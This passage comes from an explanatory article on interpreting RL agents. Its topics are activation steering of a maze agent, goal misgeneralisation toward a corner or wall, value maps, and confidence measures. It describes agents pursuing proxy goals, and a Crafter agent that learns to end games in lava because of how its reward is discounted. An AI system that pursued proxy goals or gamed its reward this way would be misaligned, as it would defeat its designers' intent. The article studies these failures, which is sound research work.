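2. Run it on a second maze and save the numbers in the eleven channels.
3. Run it on the first maze again, but overwrite the eleven channels with the saved numbers.
4. Check whether the likeliest move has changed.

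If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, a swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40% when it was somewhere else. The difference supports the researchers' interpretation, though the 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little other information. The channels may still have mattered in the 60% of cases where the cheese was somewhere else but the most likely move stayed the same. An agent already heading for the corner, for example, may make the same move wherever the cheese seems to be.

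A second measure gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes and, for comparison, did the same with eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters only when the cheese-tracking channels are swapped, as the researchers predicted. But even with the cheese in the same place, swapping these channels changed behaviour more than swapping random ones did. The researchers said the figures were weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suspected they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. Averaging over the whole maze also hides large changes at a few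 important squares, because little changes at the many corridor squares.

The researchers next tried to steer the agent. They chose a target square and set a single activation, at the matching place in channel 55, to 5.5, about nine times the usual value for cheese. The agent often went to the target, even though they had changed only one of 32,768 activations and done no further training.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted every free square in turn and calculated the normalised path probability to each target. In 13-by-13 mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These are averages per step, so the small difference between them compounds over a route. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the agent would have a 1.3% chance of walking straight to the target. At 0.695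 per step, the chance would be 2.6%.

The edits were less successful the further the target was from the route to the top-right corner, but they still raised the path probability at every distance. Replying to a reader of the original post, Turner guessed that in the largest mazes the method worked about 50% of the time for targets in the top left and 14% for those in the bottom right.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also respond to cheese in ways the researchers did not find. Not all maze agents track their targets this way. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* did not find a dedicated channel for each target in a later agent that collects several keys.

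### Removing the cheese and strengthening the corner

Mini and colleagues also changed all the activations in that layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the agent at the start, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They called the difference the *cheese vector* and subtracted it from the network's activations wherever the agent was in the maze. They then drew three vector fields: the original, the altered one and the difference between them.

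The intervention reduced the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. Adding random numbers of a similar size made the policy incoherent instead, so disturbing the network doesn't by itself explain the result.

Adding the vector had almost no effect, although it should have made the agent keener if the vector represented how much the agent wants cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Both results fit a simpler explanation, that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the network at that position. In several mazes, subtracting the vector gave the same vector field as a maze with no cheese. In a few mazes the fields differed, so the explanation is incomplete.

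Turner made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version that had an open path to the extreme top right. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, even in the maze where the agent had stopped at the dead end. Subtracting it did nothing, and Turner could not explain why. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. At ten or twenty times the normal strength, the corner vector distorted the policy.

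Turner then repeated the cheese experiment on the other networks trained by Langosco and colleagues. It worked for essentially all those that ever detoured towards cheese, though the evidence was ambiguous for the network with a 2-by-2 training region, which rarely detoured. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square never detoured, so there was no cheese-seeking behaviour to remove.

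*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up from July 2023, examined the network's last convolutional layer. Many channels there correspond to a direction to move in. That direction leads to the cheese when the cheese is in the top-right 5-by-5 region, but often leads to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The network adds up the channels' contributions towards each route, and the agent takes the route with the larger total.

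### What "several context-dependent goals" means

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which. They mean that the same unmodified network competently navigates to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others, and that features of the maze help to predict which it will do. The vector fields, the predictions and the edits all support this.

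An agent whose destination depends on the context can still have a single, fixed objective. Suppose an agent values the cheese and the corner at 10 points each, discounts by 0.9 for every step after the first, as in the corridor, and goes to whichever is then worth more. At a fork 4 steps from the cheese and 12 from the corner, the cheese is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 and the corner 10 × 0.9¹¹ = 3.14, so the agent goes to the cheese. If the distances are swapped, it goes to the corner under the same scoring rule.

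The real agent doesn't seem to follow that rule. If it did, the number of steps from the fork to the corner should matter as much as the number to the cheese. But the distance to the corner alone predicted the outcome with only 70.9% accuracy, slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". The most useful feature was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, which the rule ignores. A more complicated fixed rule might still fit.

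The word "goal" also leaves open whether the edits change the agent's motivation or its belief about where the cheese is. In the discussion of the original post, a reader asked why Mini and colleagues called channel 55 part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just hold that belief. Turner replied that a motivation has to be built from simple parts, and that changing the agent's "belief" about the cheese's location counts as redirecting the motivation. The steering results fit both descriptions. But adding the cheese vector did not make the agent keener to reach the cheese, which fits the reader's description better. It suggests that the researchers had found where the network registers the cheese, and not what determines how strongly the agent is drawn there.

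Commenters also disagreed about what the agent shows about training. Turner argued that going to the corner was never enough to earn the full reward in the 5-by-5 setting, because the agent still had to find the cheese once it got there. On this view, the agent's behaviour disproves the idea that training simply selects goals that maximise reward. Another commenter doubted that anyone held such a strong version of that idea.

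An agent could have earned the reward in training by following a single rule: go up and right until the cheese is close, then go to the cheese. An agent following this rule would also pass cheese that was far from its route. But the rule can't account for the maze in which the agent was three squares from the cheese and turned away towards the corner.

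## What does a value map show about what an agent expects?

The maze study's maps all came from the actor, whereas a value map comes from the critic. Each colour shows the return the critic predicts from that square under the agent's current policy. A square may be pale because little reward lies ahead, because plenty of reward lies ahead but far away, or because the agent is bad at reaching a nearby reward.

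The forecast can also be out of date. If a single round of training turned the corridor's coin-flipping agent into the always-right agent, the correct value of cell 4 would jump from 7.12 to 10, but the critic would still output 7.12 until training corrected it. Real policies change in smaller steps, so the lag is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) describes the critic's learning as a tracking problem, in which the critic has to catch up whenever the actor changes because the agent then visits different states and collects different returns from them. A value map drawn during training may therefore describe a slightly earlier version of the agent.

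### The critic does not choose the moves

The maze and CoinRun agents were both trained with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method in which the actor picks every move. The critic provides a baseline for judging those moves during training but, as *Distilling Reinforcement Learning into Single-Batch Datasets* (2025) points out, has no role afterwards. Deleting the critic's output from the finished maze agent would not change the agent's behaviour.

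Bista calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument". Training needs a critic because the same reward can be good in one state and poor in another. A faulty critic can train the actor to favour worse actions, so its errors can affect the agent's behaviour even though the finished agent never uses the critic.

A critic can influence what an actor represents even when the two don't share a network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared PPO agents whose actor and critic share a network with agents that keep the two separate. The separate actors carried 37% more information about state values than the shared ones, although they weren't directly trained to hold any. The paper attributes this to the critic's estimates affecting which moves the actor learns, and therefore which states appear in its later training data.

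Agents without a separate actor, such as DQN, use the values to choose their moves. A bright region in a DQN agent's value map is therefore tied to its behaviour much more directly than one in the map of an agent with a separate actor, so it helps if the caption names the training method.

### When actor and critic disagree

Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on levels where the coin, its only source of reward, was always beside the end wall. They then ran the trained critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An agent at the end wall with no coin there has no reward left to collect, so the critic's high forecast was wrong.

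They then made the end wall permeable. An agent that steered by the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall, where the value was highest, or come back to it after passing through. The real agent reached the wall 114 times and walked on through it every time.

Langosco and colleagues conclude that neither the actor nor the critic learned the intended goal of getting the coin. The actor's substitute was moving right, and the critic's was reaching the wall. The word "goal" suits the actor better, since the critic takes no actions and so can't pursue anything. The critic's output was high in scenes resembling those just before a reward in training, and training included no scenes from beyond the wall. PPO also has no mechanism to keep the actor and critic in agreement in a new kind of level. A value map of this agent would be brightest at the wall, and a reader who took that spot for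 the agent's destination would mispredict its behaviour.

### One small map for every goal

Some agents take their goal as an extra input, so a researcher can compute the value of every position for every goal. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) trained such goal-conditioned agents to explore. For small grid worlds, they drew the values as a large heatmap made up of smaller ones. Each smaller heatmap shows the value of reaching one goal tile from every other tile.

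The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which also ends the attempt. If it is certain to arrive in n steps, the value is γⁿ, so the map's colours show how many steps away the goal is. With γ at 0.9, a goal one step away has a value of 0.9 and a goal ten steps away has a value of 0.35. The corridor's rule would give 1 for a goal one step away, because it does not discount the next reward.

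For an agent that may fail, they mix time with chance. A value of 0.35 could mean certain arrival in ten steps or a 35% chance of being there immediately and no chance after that. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on this ambiguity. If the value is V, the chance of arriving within n steps is at least

(V − γⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − γⁿ⁺¹)

With V at 0.5 and gamma at 0.9, for example, the agent has at least a 44% chance of arriving within 20 steps.

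One of their grids has four rooms, and the agent can enter the bottom-left room but never leave it. The tiles in that room have values close to zero for every goal outside it. A tile in the bottom-right corner has a value close to zero in every heatmap because the game ends there. Both features would be hard to identify from an ordinary value map with a single goal, where a pale, low-value area might just be far from the goal. An area that is pale for many goals, including nearby ones, is more likely to be a trap or a dead end.

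The critic only estimates these values, so an unreachable goal's value is close to zero but not exactly zero. The method multiplies each goal's value by how rarely the agent has visited it, then sends the agent to the goal with the highest product. With perfect estimates, the agent would never pick an unreachable goal. In the two grids that had unreachable goals, it still picked some, but only about an eighth as often as an agent that chose goals by rarity alone.

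Yang and colleagues also use the values to detect errors. In a game without chance, the correct value cannot fall while the agent is on its way to the goal. If the estimate falls below what it was when the agent chose the goal, the program discards that goal and picks another. A reader can make a similar check on a map by tracing the agent's route and looking for a dip, which in such a game means that the agent took a wrong turn or an estimate is wrong.

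### Values that leak through walls

A value map can look smooth and still fail to account for walls. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, drew maps for agents that learn to reach goals in a maze only from recorded journeys, without practising themselves. With an ordinary neural network, places just across a wall from the goal got high values, even though the agent would have had to go a long way round. Kang and colleagues call this overgeneralisation. For example, a place two steps from the goal in a straight line but 30 steps away on foot should have a value of about 0.04 on the scale used above, but a critic that doesn't account for the wall would put it at 0.81.

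To find the cause, they swapped the networks of two training methods. GCIVL normally uses an ordinary network, and its values leaked. QRL's values followed the corridors. It normally uses a network built so that its outputs behave like travel times, which may differ between the outward and return journeys, but a detour never shortens them. GCIVL's values leaked much less with QRL's network, while QRL failed to learn usable values with the ordinary one.

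Kang and colleagues conclude that the type of network causes the leak, not the training objective. The GCIVL comparison is better evidence for this than the QRL one, because QRL with the ordinary network failed in a different way. A faithful map in a maze also didn't guarantee a good agent on other tasks. QRL with its own network almost never succeeded at robot-arm tasks, even where plain GCIVL learned reliably.

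The maze agent from the previous experiments was also more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line. That agent works from an image, and its choices come from an actor, so the two effects may have different causes. In either case, a bright square behind a wall may reflect how the network handles distance, so it isn't reliable evidence that the agent is interested in that square.

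### Editing one item at a time

Maps of mazes vary the agent's position. In a richer game, position may matter less than what the agent is carrying or how thirsty it is, which a map of positions cannot show. To show such effects, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited single items in a state and compared the critic's outputs in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*.

The agent plays Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. It gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and can eventually mine a diamond. In each game, it earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements. It also gains 0.1 points for every unit of health it recovers and loses 0.1 points for every unit it loses. Health has a maximum of 9 and falls when the agent runs out of food, water or energy. Every game has a new map, and the agent's input shows only the area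 around it.

The agent trained with PPO, with gamma at 0.99, and had no memory of earlier steps. Training ran for 100 billion steps, but the main experiments use a checkpoint from 10 billion, when progress had begun to slow. The researchers had this agent play 10,000 new games to provide states for their tests. The tests all follow the same procedure:

1. Select states with the relevant property, such as an agent facing a diamond.
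2. Make copies of each state that differ in one or two chosen items.
3. Use the rules of the game to decide in advance how the copies should rank.
4. Run the critic on every copy.
5. Count the states in which the critic's ranking matches.

These copies are counterfactual states in which only the chosen items are changed. The procedure doesn't involve the actor, so it tests the forecasts rather than the behaviour.

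### Why value falls as the inventory fills

The study's main discovery began with a plot of the critic's output during one game. The value started high, fell quickly and stayed near zero for most of the game. By step 300 the agent had nearly every achievement except the diamond. The value rose again briefly around step 610, when the agent found a diamond.

The decline makes sense because each achievement in Crafter gives a reward only once per game, so the rewards run out. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced Crafter, gives 22 as the highest achievable total. But an agent without memory has no record of what it has already done. Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic was relying on the inventory, since an agent carrying stone tools has usually already collected the rewards for wood, stone and the tools.

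The critic's value generally fell as wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe were added one after another to an empty inventory. In a second test, inventories were swapped between two moments in each of the 10,000 games, one a fifth of the way through and the other four-fifths through. In 89.06% of the pairs, the late inventory gave a lower value than the early one in both scenes. Random rankings would give 25%. Excluding the 100 pairs with identical inventories raises the rate to 89.96%.

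Naderi and colleagues say that the critic has learned that the world's reward is finite, but they also call its use of the inventory a heuristic, which is a better description. If a beginner were given a set of stone tools at the start of the game, it would still have all 22 achievements to collect and would be better equipped, so a correct forecast would go up. The critic's forecast goes down because, in training, a full inventory almost always meant that the agent had already collected most of the rewards. This heuristic works well in normal play but fails when the state is edited to add the tools.

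### Why ending the game can pay

Of the 10,000 games, 69.0% ended with the agent walking into lava. The rate was 78.0% when it had mined a diamond and 64.2% when it had not. The study describes this behaviour in psychological terms, but the reward arithmetic is enough to explain it.

Suppose the agent has every achievement and full health. It can only earn more reward by losing health and recovering it. Losing a point on the next step gives a reward of −0.1. Recovering it 20 steps later gives a discounted reward of 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.082, for a net loss of 0.018. Because the loss always comes before the recovery, discounting makes every such exchange negative. Entering lava ends the game with no further reward or penalty, so its return is 0, which is slightly better.

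The critic helps train the agent to step into lava. If the critic forecasts −0.018 and the agent then steps into lava, the result is 0.018 better than the forecast. The estimated advantage is positive, so PPO makes the move more likely.

Agents without a diamond could still gain at least one point, but discounting greatly reduces the value of distant points. With gamma at 0.99, a diamond 200 steps away adds only 0.135 to the value even if the agent is sure to find it, and one 500 steps away adds less than 0.01. This agent mined a diamond in only 35.0% of games. If food or water is also running low, the expected losses can easily outweigh the remaining expected gain.

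The states just before the lava mostly fit this account. The critic's value was negative in 71.84% of them, and in 99.2% the agent's food, water or energy was at 2 or below. In 57.2%, the agent still had full health, so it ended the game before its health began to fall. These figures would be stronger evidence if compared with the same figures for ordinary late-game states, where supplies may often be low too. In more than a quarter of cases the value was not negative, so some of the agents may have entered the lava by accident.

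Naderi and colleagues then trained a second agent for 10 billion steps with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. Entering lava now gives a return of −2 when the forecast is close to zero, so training strongly discourages it. The agent also benefits from delaying death, since a death 300 steps away lowers the current return by only about 0.1. The new agent stopped ending its games this way, and it did better at the two hardest achievements, mining a diamond and eating a ripe plant, probably because both take time. The penalty would also teach an agent to avoid accidental falls, so we can't tell from the improvement alone how many of the original deaths served to end the game. The penalty also changes the reward, so the two agents' values are forecasts of different totals.

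*CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the same game, adds a penalty of 10 for dying and gives the same reason, that agents otherwise end the game early once they have collected the available rewards. Its agents' 20,000 recorded games lasted 7,887 steps on average, and 13,800 reached the 10,000-step limit. The games that Naderi and colleagues recorded without a penalty had a median length of 632 steps, and only five reached the limit. *CrafterDojo*'s agents also differ in other ways, including having a memory and, in half of their recorded games, an additional reward for gathering items.

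### Diamonds, plants and water

The critic's response to a diamond is a harder test of what it has learned, because a diamond is useful only to an agent with an iron pickaxe. The researchers took the state just before the agent's first diamond in each successful game and made four versions of it, varying whether the agent had the pickaxe and whether any diamonds were visible. They predicted that the version with both would have the highest value. They left out 21 states in which the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe straight away.

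The test for iron works the same way with a stone pickaxe. The test for plants changes a ripe plant into an unripe one, which the agent can't yet eat.

For water, the researchers measured how much the critic's value rose when water was in view. The value should rise, and it should rise more for an agent with low health and no water left in its body than for one with plenty of either or both. They tested eight versions of each state, with water in view or not, health at 2 or 9, and the internal water level at 0 or 9. The food test replaces water with cows.

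| Test | Prediction | States | Critic's ranking matches | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Plant | Ripe above unripe | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
| Water | Adds most when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
| Food | Adds most when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23% |

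The last column gives the score of a critic that outputs independent random numbers. For water and food, the right increase has a 1/4 chance of being the largest of four, and the largest has a 15/16 chance of being above zero, so the score is 15/64.

All five results are far above random, but some very simple critics would be too. A critic that added one bonus for a visible diamond and a separate bonus for a pickaxe would score 100%, because it would always rank the version with both highest. The inventory result makes this explanation unlikely. If extra items generally lower the value, a critic that treated the two separately would assign a higher value to a diamond without a pickaxe. A more direct test would check whether a diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't.

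The water test does make that kind of comparison, and its separate results are more informative than the total. With health low, water added more value for a thirsty agent than for one with a full supply in 98.47% of states. For thirsty agents, it added more at low health than at full health in only 85.63%. The corresponding figures for food are 99.82% and 83.53%. The critic's values therefore reflect thirst and hunger in nearly all states, and most of the mismatches come from the health comparisons.

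Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit *world model*, an internal representation of how the game works that can predict what will happen. The rankings show only that the critic's forecast depends on combinations of items that matter under the rules. A critic could learn this from the returns that followed such combinations in training, without representing what the next state will look like. Its output is a single number, which gives no direct evidence that it represents the next state.

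### What limits these results

All the main results come from one training run with one random seed. The margins of error are narrow, such as 94.92% to 96.27% for the diamond test, but they account only for variation in which states were chosen. An agent trained the same way from a different seed might produce quite different figures.

The edits also may not isolate the value of a diamond or a ripe plant. To remove a diamond, the researchers replaced it with stone, which blocks the way as a diamond does but which the agent can also mine, so part of the difference in value may come from the stone. An unripe plant may ripen later, so the plant test compares a meal now with a possible meal later. On average, the ripe plant raised the value by 0.652, less than the full point for eating it.

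The diamond, iron and plant tests use only moments just before the agent succeeded. They show that the critic responds correctly when the item is right in front of an agent ready to take it. The result might be different for a diamond at the edge of the screen, or one the agent needs another 50 steps to reach.

The method does not work for common materials. An agent needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, so by the logic of the diamond test, stone should have a higher value when the agent has the pickaxe. It usually has a lower value, because stone is everywhere, so one more piece adds little, and the fuller inventory lowers the value by more than that. A failed ranking can mean that the critic has not learned a rule, or that it has learned the rule but something else affects the value more.

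### The Crafter agent during training

The researchers saved checkpoints throughout training and recorded how often the agent completed each achievement. The table gives a selection, as percentages of games.

| Training steps | Collect wood | Collect stone | Collect iron | Make iron pickaxe | Collect diamond | Eat plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
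| 1 million | 89.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 million | 100.0 | 76.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 million | 100.0 | 97.4 | 76.5 | 35.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 74.4 | 14.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.6 | 30.5 | 20.3 |
| 100 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 41.7 | 52.8 |

The skills appear in the order the game requires them. Small differences near the bottom of the table mean little, because the percentages there seem to come from batches of only a few dozen games. The 10-billion-step agent got a diamond in 30.5% of games in this log and in 35.0% of the 10,000 evaluation games.

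Naderi and colleagues plotted the agent's success at collecting diamonds, iron and plants alongside the critic's score for each item on the ranking test. Before the agent first collected an item, the critic's score for it could fluctuate. Once the agent began to succeed, the score rose.

Each checkpoint's critic ranked the same test states, which came from games played by the 10-billion-step agent. No early agent had reached these states, so a good score from an early critic could easily be luck. The curves also can't show whether the forecasts or the skill came first, because the critic can't learn that diamonds bring reward until the agent has mined some, and the actor learns to mine them partly from the critic's forecasts.

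### Splitting a value by time

Naderi and colleagues suggest that a single number may be too narrow a summary of a state, and that a list of numbers could replace it. Towers (2025) had already developed one such list by splitting a value into the reward the agent expects at each future step. That work, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, builds on *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024).

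Towers gives the example of a drone that can fly up or down, with gamma at 0.95. Up leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, and down leads to four coins worth 1 point each. The Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which look like two versions of much the same thing. Split by time, they are clearly different:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
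| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes pay 4 points before discounting. Down has the higher value only because its rewards start sooner.

The expected rewards in the split always add up to the ordinary value, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. But the split can't be recovered from the total, since many different splits have the same total. The network therefore needs extra outputs, one for each of the next N steps and one for everything later. During training, the program compares the first output with the reward the agent received, and each of the others with the network's own forecast from the next state, shifted by one step. Training on the total alone did not produce the right split.

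A researcher can't apply this to a finished agent without retraining it. Towers retrained DQN agents for three Atari games, using the original agents as teachers. The new agents came close to the originals' scores but ran about 10% slower.

In the shooting game Space Invaders, the forecasts for the next 40 steps peak every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the agent can hit an alien. In Breakout, the peaks are about 15 steps apart. Later peaks are lower and wider because the agent's exact timing becomes harder to predict. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers compared firing with doing nothing. Firing brought a similar reward slightly sooner, and after that the two forecasts were the same, so the two Q-values differ because of the short delay.

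Splitting the value into a reward forecast for each future step also allows a saliency map for each forecast. In Breakout, the forecast for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the forecast for 40 steps ahead depended more on the bricks.

The plots are hard to read without some knowledge of reinforcement learning, so Towers had a language model turn them into short descriptions. In a test, 100 people had to work out which of four goals a Ms Pac-Man agent had trained for. They were right 34.9% of the time with these descriptions, compared with 25% for guessing. Videos of the agent's past behaviour in similar situations worked better, at 53.0%.

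The method would suit the late stages of a Crafter game. It would show an expected loss of 0.1 on the next step and a gain of 0.082 twenty steps later, where a single value of −0.018 suggests that almost nothing will happen. With 40 outputs, though, the reward for a diamond 300 steps away would be combined in the final output with all other rewards beyond step 40. Towers's alternative is to let each output cover several steps. Forty outputs of ten steps each would reach step 400, but the plot would then show the timing of a reward only to within ten steps.

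## How can a map show how sure an agent is?

A value map doesn't show how reliable the critic's predictions are or how strongly the actor favours one move. People call both "confidence", but the word covers three quantities that can differ widely in the same state. *Decisiveness* is how much the policy concentrates probability on one action. The *spread of outcomes* is how much chance makes the return vary between games. *Ignorance* is how little the agent has learned about similar states.

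Researchers call uncertainty from chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty from ignorance *epistemic*. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (2024) shows the difference in a grid game that sometimes pushes the agent down, whatever move it chose. More data always reduced the epistemic uncertainty. It can't remove the aleatoric uncertainty, which increased when the pushes were more frequent.

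| Quantity | Usual measure | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Highest action probability, or entropy | Any agent with an actor |
| Spread of outcomes | Variance of the predicted returns | Agents that learn a distribution of returns, such as QR-DQN |
| Ignorance | Disagreement among networks | A group of separately trained networks |

The maze and Crafter agents have one actor and a critic with a single output, so a map made from their networks can show only decisiveness. To map the other two quantities, a researcher would have to replay the game many times from each square or train more networks.

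### Measuring decisiveness

Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, present a toolkit that scores a trained agent at each step of a game on up to seven measures, each designed to run from −1 to 1. Its confidence measure uses *entropy*, which is higher the more evenly a policy spreads its probability. For n actions:

J = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

confidence = 1 − 2J

J is the normalised entropy. It is 0 if one action has all the probability and 1 if all actions are equally likely, so confidence runs from 1 down to −1. For agents with an actor, the toolkit also computes a measure called riskiness:

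riskiness = 2 × (highest probability − second-highest probability) − 1

With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the numerator of the entropy formula is 0.940 in natural logarithms, and the denominator, log 4, is 1.386. J is therefore 0.678 and confidence is about −0.36. Riskiness is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

| Probabilities of four actions | Highest probability | Confidence | Riskiness |
|---|---|---|---|
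| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 0.33 | −0.58 | −1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 |

The measures rank the second and third rows differently. The agent with a 70% favourite looks more decided by its highest probability, but the 50–50 agent gets a better entropy score because it has ruled out two actions. Two confidence maps of the same network can therefore differ on which of two squares looks more confident. An entropy score of 0 is also not a natural halfway point, because the favourite needs a probability of about 0.81 to reach it when the other three actions are equally likely.

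The score also depends on what counts as an action. Suppose the maze network is certain to go left but splits the probability evenly among its three outputs for that move. Its confidence is only 0.19 if the program counts all 15 outputs separately, but 1 if it merges outputs that have the same effect.

### The Frozen Lake maps

In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) drew maps that show both an agent's policy and how decisive it is. Their agent crosses a frozen lake, a 12-by-12 grid in which 20% of the squares are holes. It starts in the top-left corner and earns 1 point for reaching the bottom-right. Falling into a hole ends the game with no points. On each square, an arrow shows the most likely move and the shading shows its probability. Squares the agent never explored are blank.

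Dagenais and David tested whether advice helps an agent learn. Before training, advisers rated some of the squares, and the program adjusted the probabilities of moving into them. After 10,000 games, the advised agents' maps generally had darker squares and fewer blanks. An agent without advice earned an average of 607 points over those games, while one with fully certain advice about the holes and the goal earned 9,444.

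Some of the dark shading may come from the advice itself. In a small worked example, one piece of half-certain advice about a hole cut the agent's probability of stepping into it from 0.25 to 0.16 before the agent had played any games.

These maps are also easier to interpret than those of a neural network. The agent keeps its policy in a table with separate entries for each square, so a square's entries change only when the agent visits it. In a neural network, training on one square also changes the output for others, so a square can turn dark even if the agent never visits it.

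### Other reasons for an undecided policy

Many training methods pay the agent a bonus for entropy, so that it keeps trying different actions. In one common form, each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the *temperature* τ sets the strength of the bonus. Applying this rule to the Q-values of the always-right corridor agent, with τ at 1, gives these probabilities of stepping right:

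| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q for right minus Q for left | 0.73 | 1.54 | 1.71 | 1.90 |
| Probability of right | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The agent looks surer closer to the prize, even though moving right is best in every cell and the Q-values are exactly correct. This is because a wrong step reduces the return by less when the prize is further away. With τ at 0.1, all four probabilities would be above 0.999 and the pattern would disappear.

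Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* that the usual entropy bonus also doesn't account for what the agent doesn't know. They describe a chain of states that ends in either a gain or a loss of 1 point, with equal probability. The agent can find out which only by reaching the end. At each state, it can continue with a tiny penalty or leave without one.

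Soft Q-learning, a standard method with an entropy bonus, gives each option a probability of 0.5 in every state. A decisiveness map would therefore show the start, which the agent sees in every game, in the same colour as the area near the far end, which it almost never reaches. The expected number of games needed to reach the end grows exponentially with the chain's length. Tarbouriech and colleagues propose weighting the bonus by ignorance, so that it fades for actions the agent knows about. Indecision in an agent trained that way would be better evidence of ignorance.

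An agent can also be undecided because two routes are equally good. If the goal is up and to the right across open ground, an agent might choose up or right with probability 0.5 each. Its confidence is then 0 and its riskiness −1, even though neither move would be a mistake.

An agent can perform well with low confidence. One of Sequeira and Gervasio's agents controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and performed very well, but its average confidence was −0.8. Hopper's actions are continuous forces, so the toolkit uses a different formula for how dispersed they are. Confidence in the foot joint rose to about 0.3 as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, when moving the foot has little effect. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the low average to the repetitive task, in which the choice of action often matters little. Training with Soft Actor-Critic, a method that rewards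 entropy, may also have lowered the average.

### What a wrong move would cost

For agents that learn Q-values, Sequeira and Gervasio prefer to measure riskiness as the Q-value of the best action minus that of the worst. In cell 3 of the corridor, this is 9 − 7.29 = 1.71, because a wrong step only delays the prize. If stepping left from cell 3 instead took the agent over a cliff, which lost it 10 points and ended the game, the gap would be 9 − (−10) = 19.

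An agent that always steps right has the same action probabilities in both versions, so its confidence is 1 in each, as is the riskiness score based on those probabilities. Despite its name, that score can't show how much is at stake.

The opposite can happen on a path along a cliff edge. Suppose three moves are safe, with a Q of 9 each, and the fourth goes over the edge, with a Q of −10. An agent that divides its probability equally among the safe moves has a confidence of −0.58 and a riskiness of −1. These scores make it look undecided, although it never steps off. The probability-based riskiness score misses the danger here because it uses only the two most likely actions, though Sequeira and Gervasio suggest it may help find situations where one action is particularly undesirable.

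The result here also depends on which Q-value gap the map uses. Best minus worst is 19, because the worst move would greatly reduce the agent's expected return. Best minus second-best is 0, because the safe moves are equally good. Best minus average, the measure in Mishra and colleagues' tool, is 4.75.

A PPO agent's critic gives only the value of each state, so there are no Q-values to compare. A researcher can estimate them by forcing each move in the simulator and adding the reward to gamma times the critic's value for the next state. For a fatal move, the estimate is just the reward, because the episode ends there. Estimates for other moves may be less reliable, because those moves can lead to states where the critic has had little training.

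### The spread of possible returns

A Q-value is an average, so it is the same for a certain 5 points as for a coin flip between 0 and 10. As Bista explains, two actions can have the same expected return but very different risks. *Distributional* reinforcement learning instead trains a network to predict the whole range of returns.

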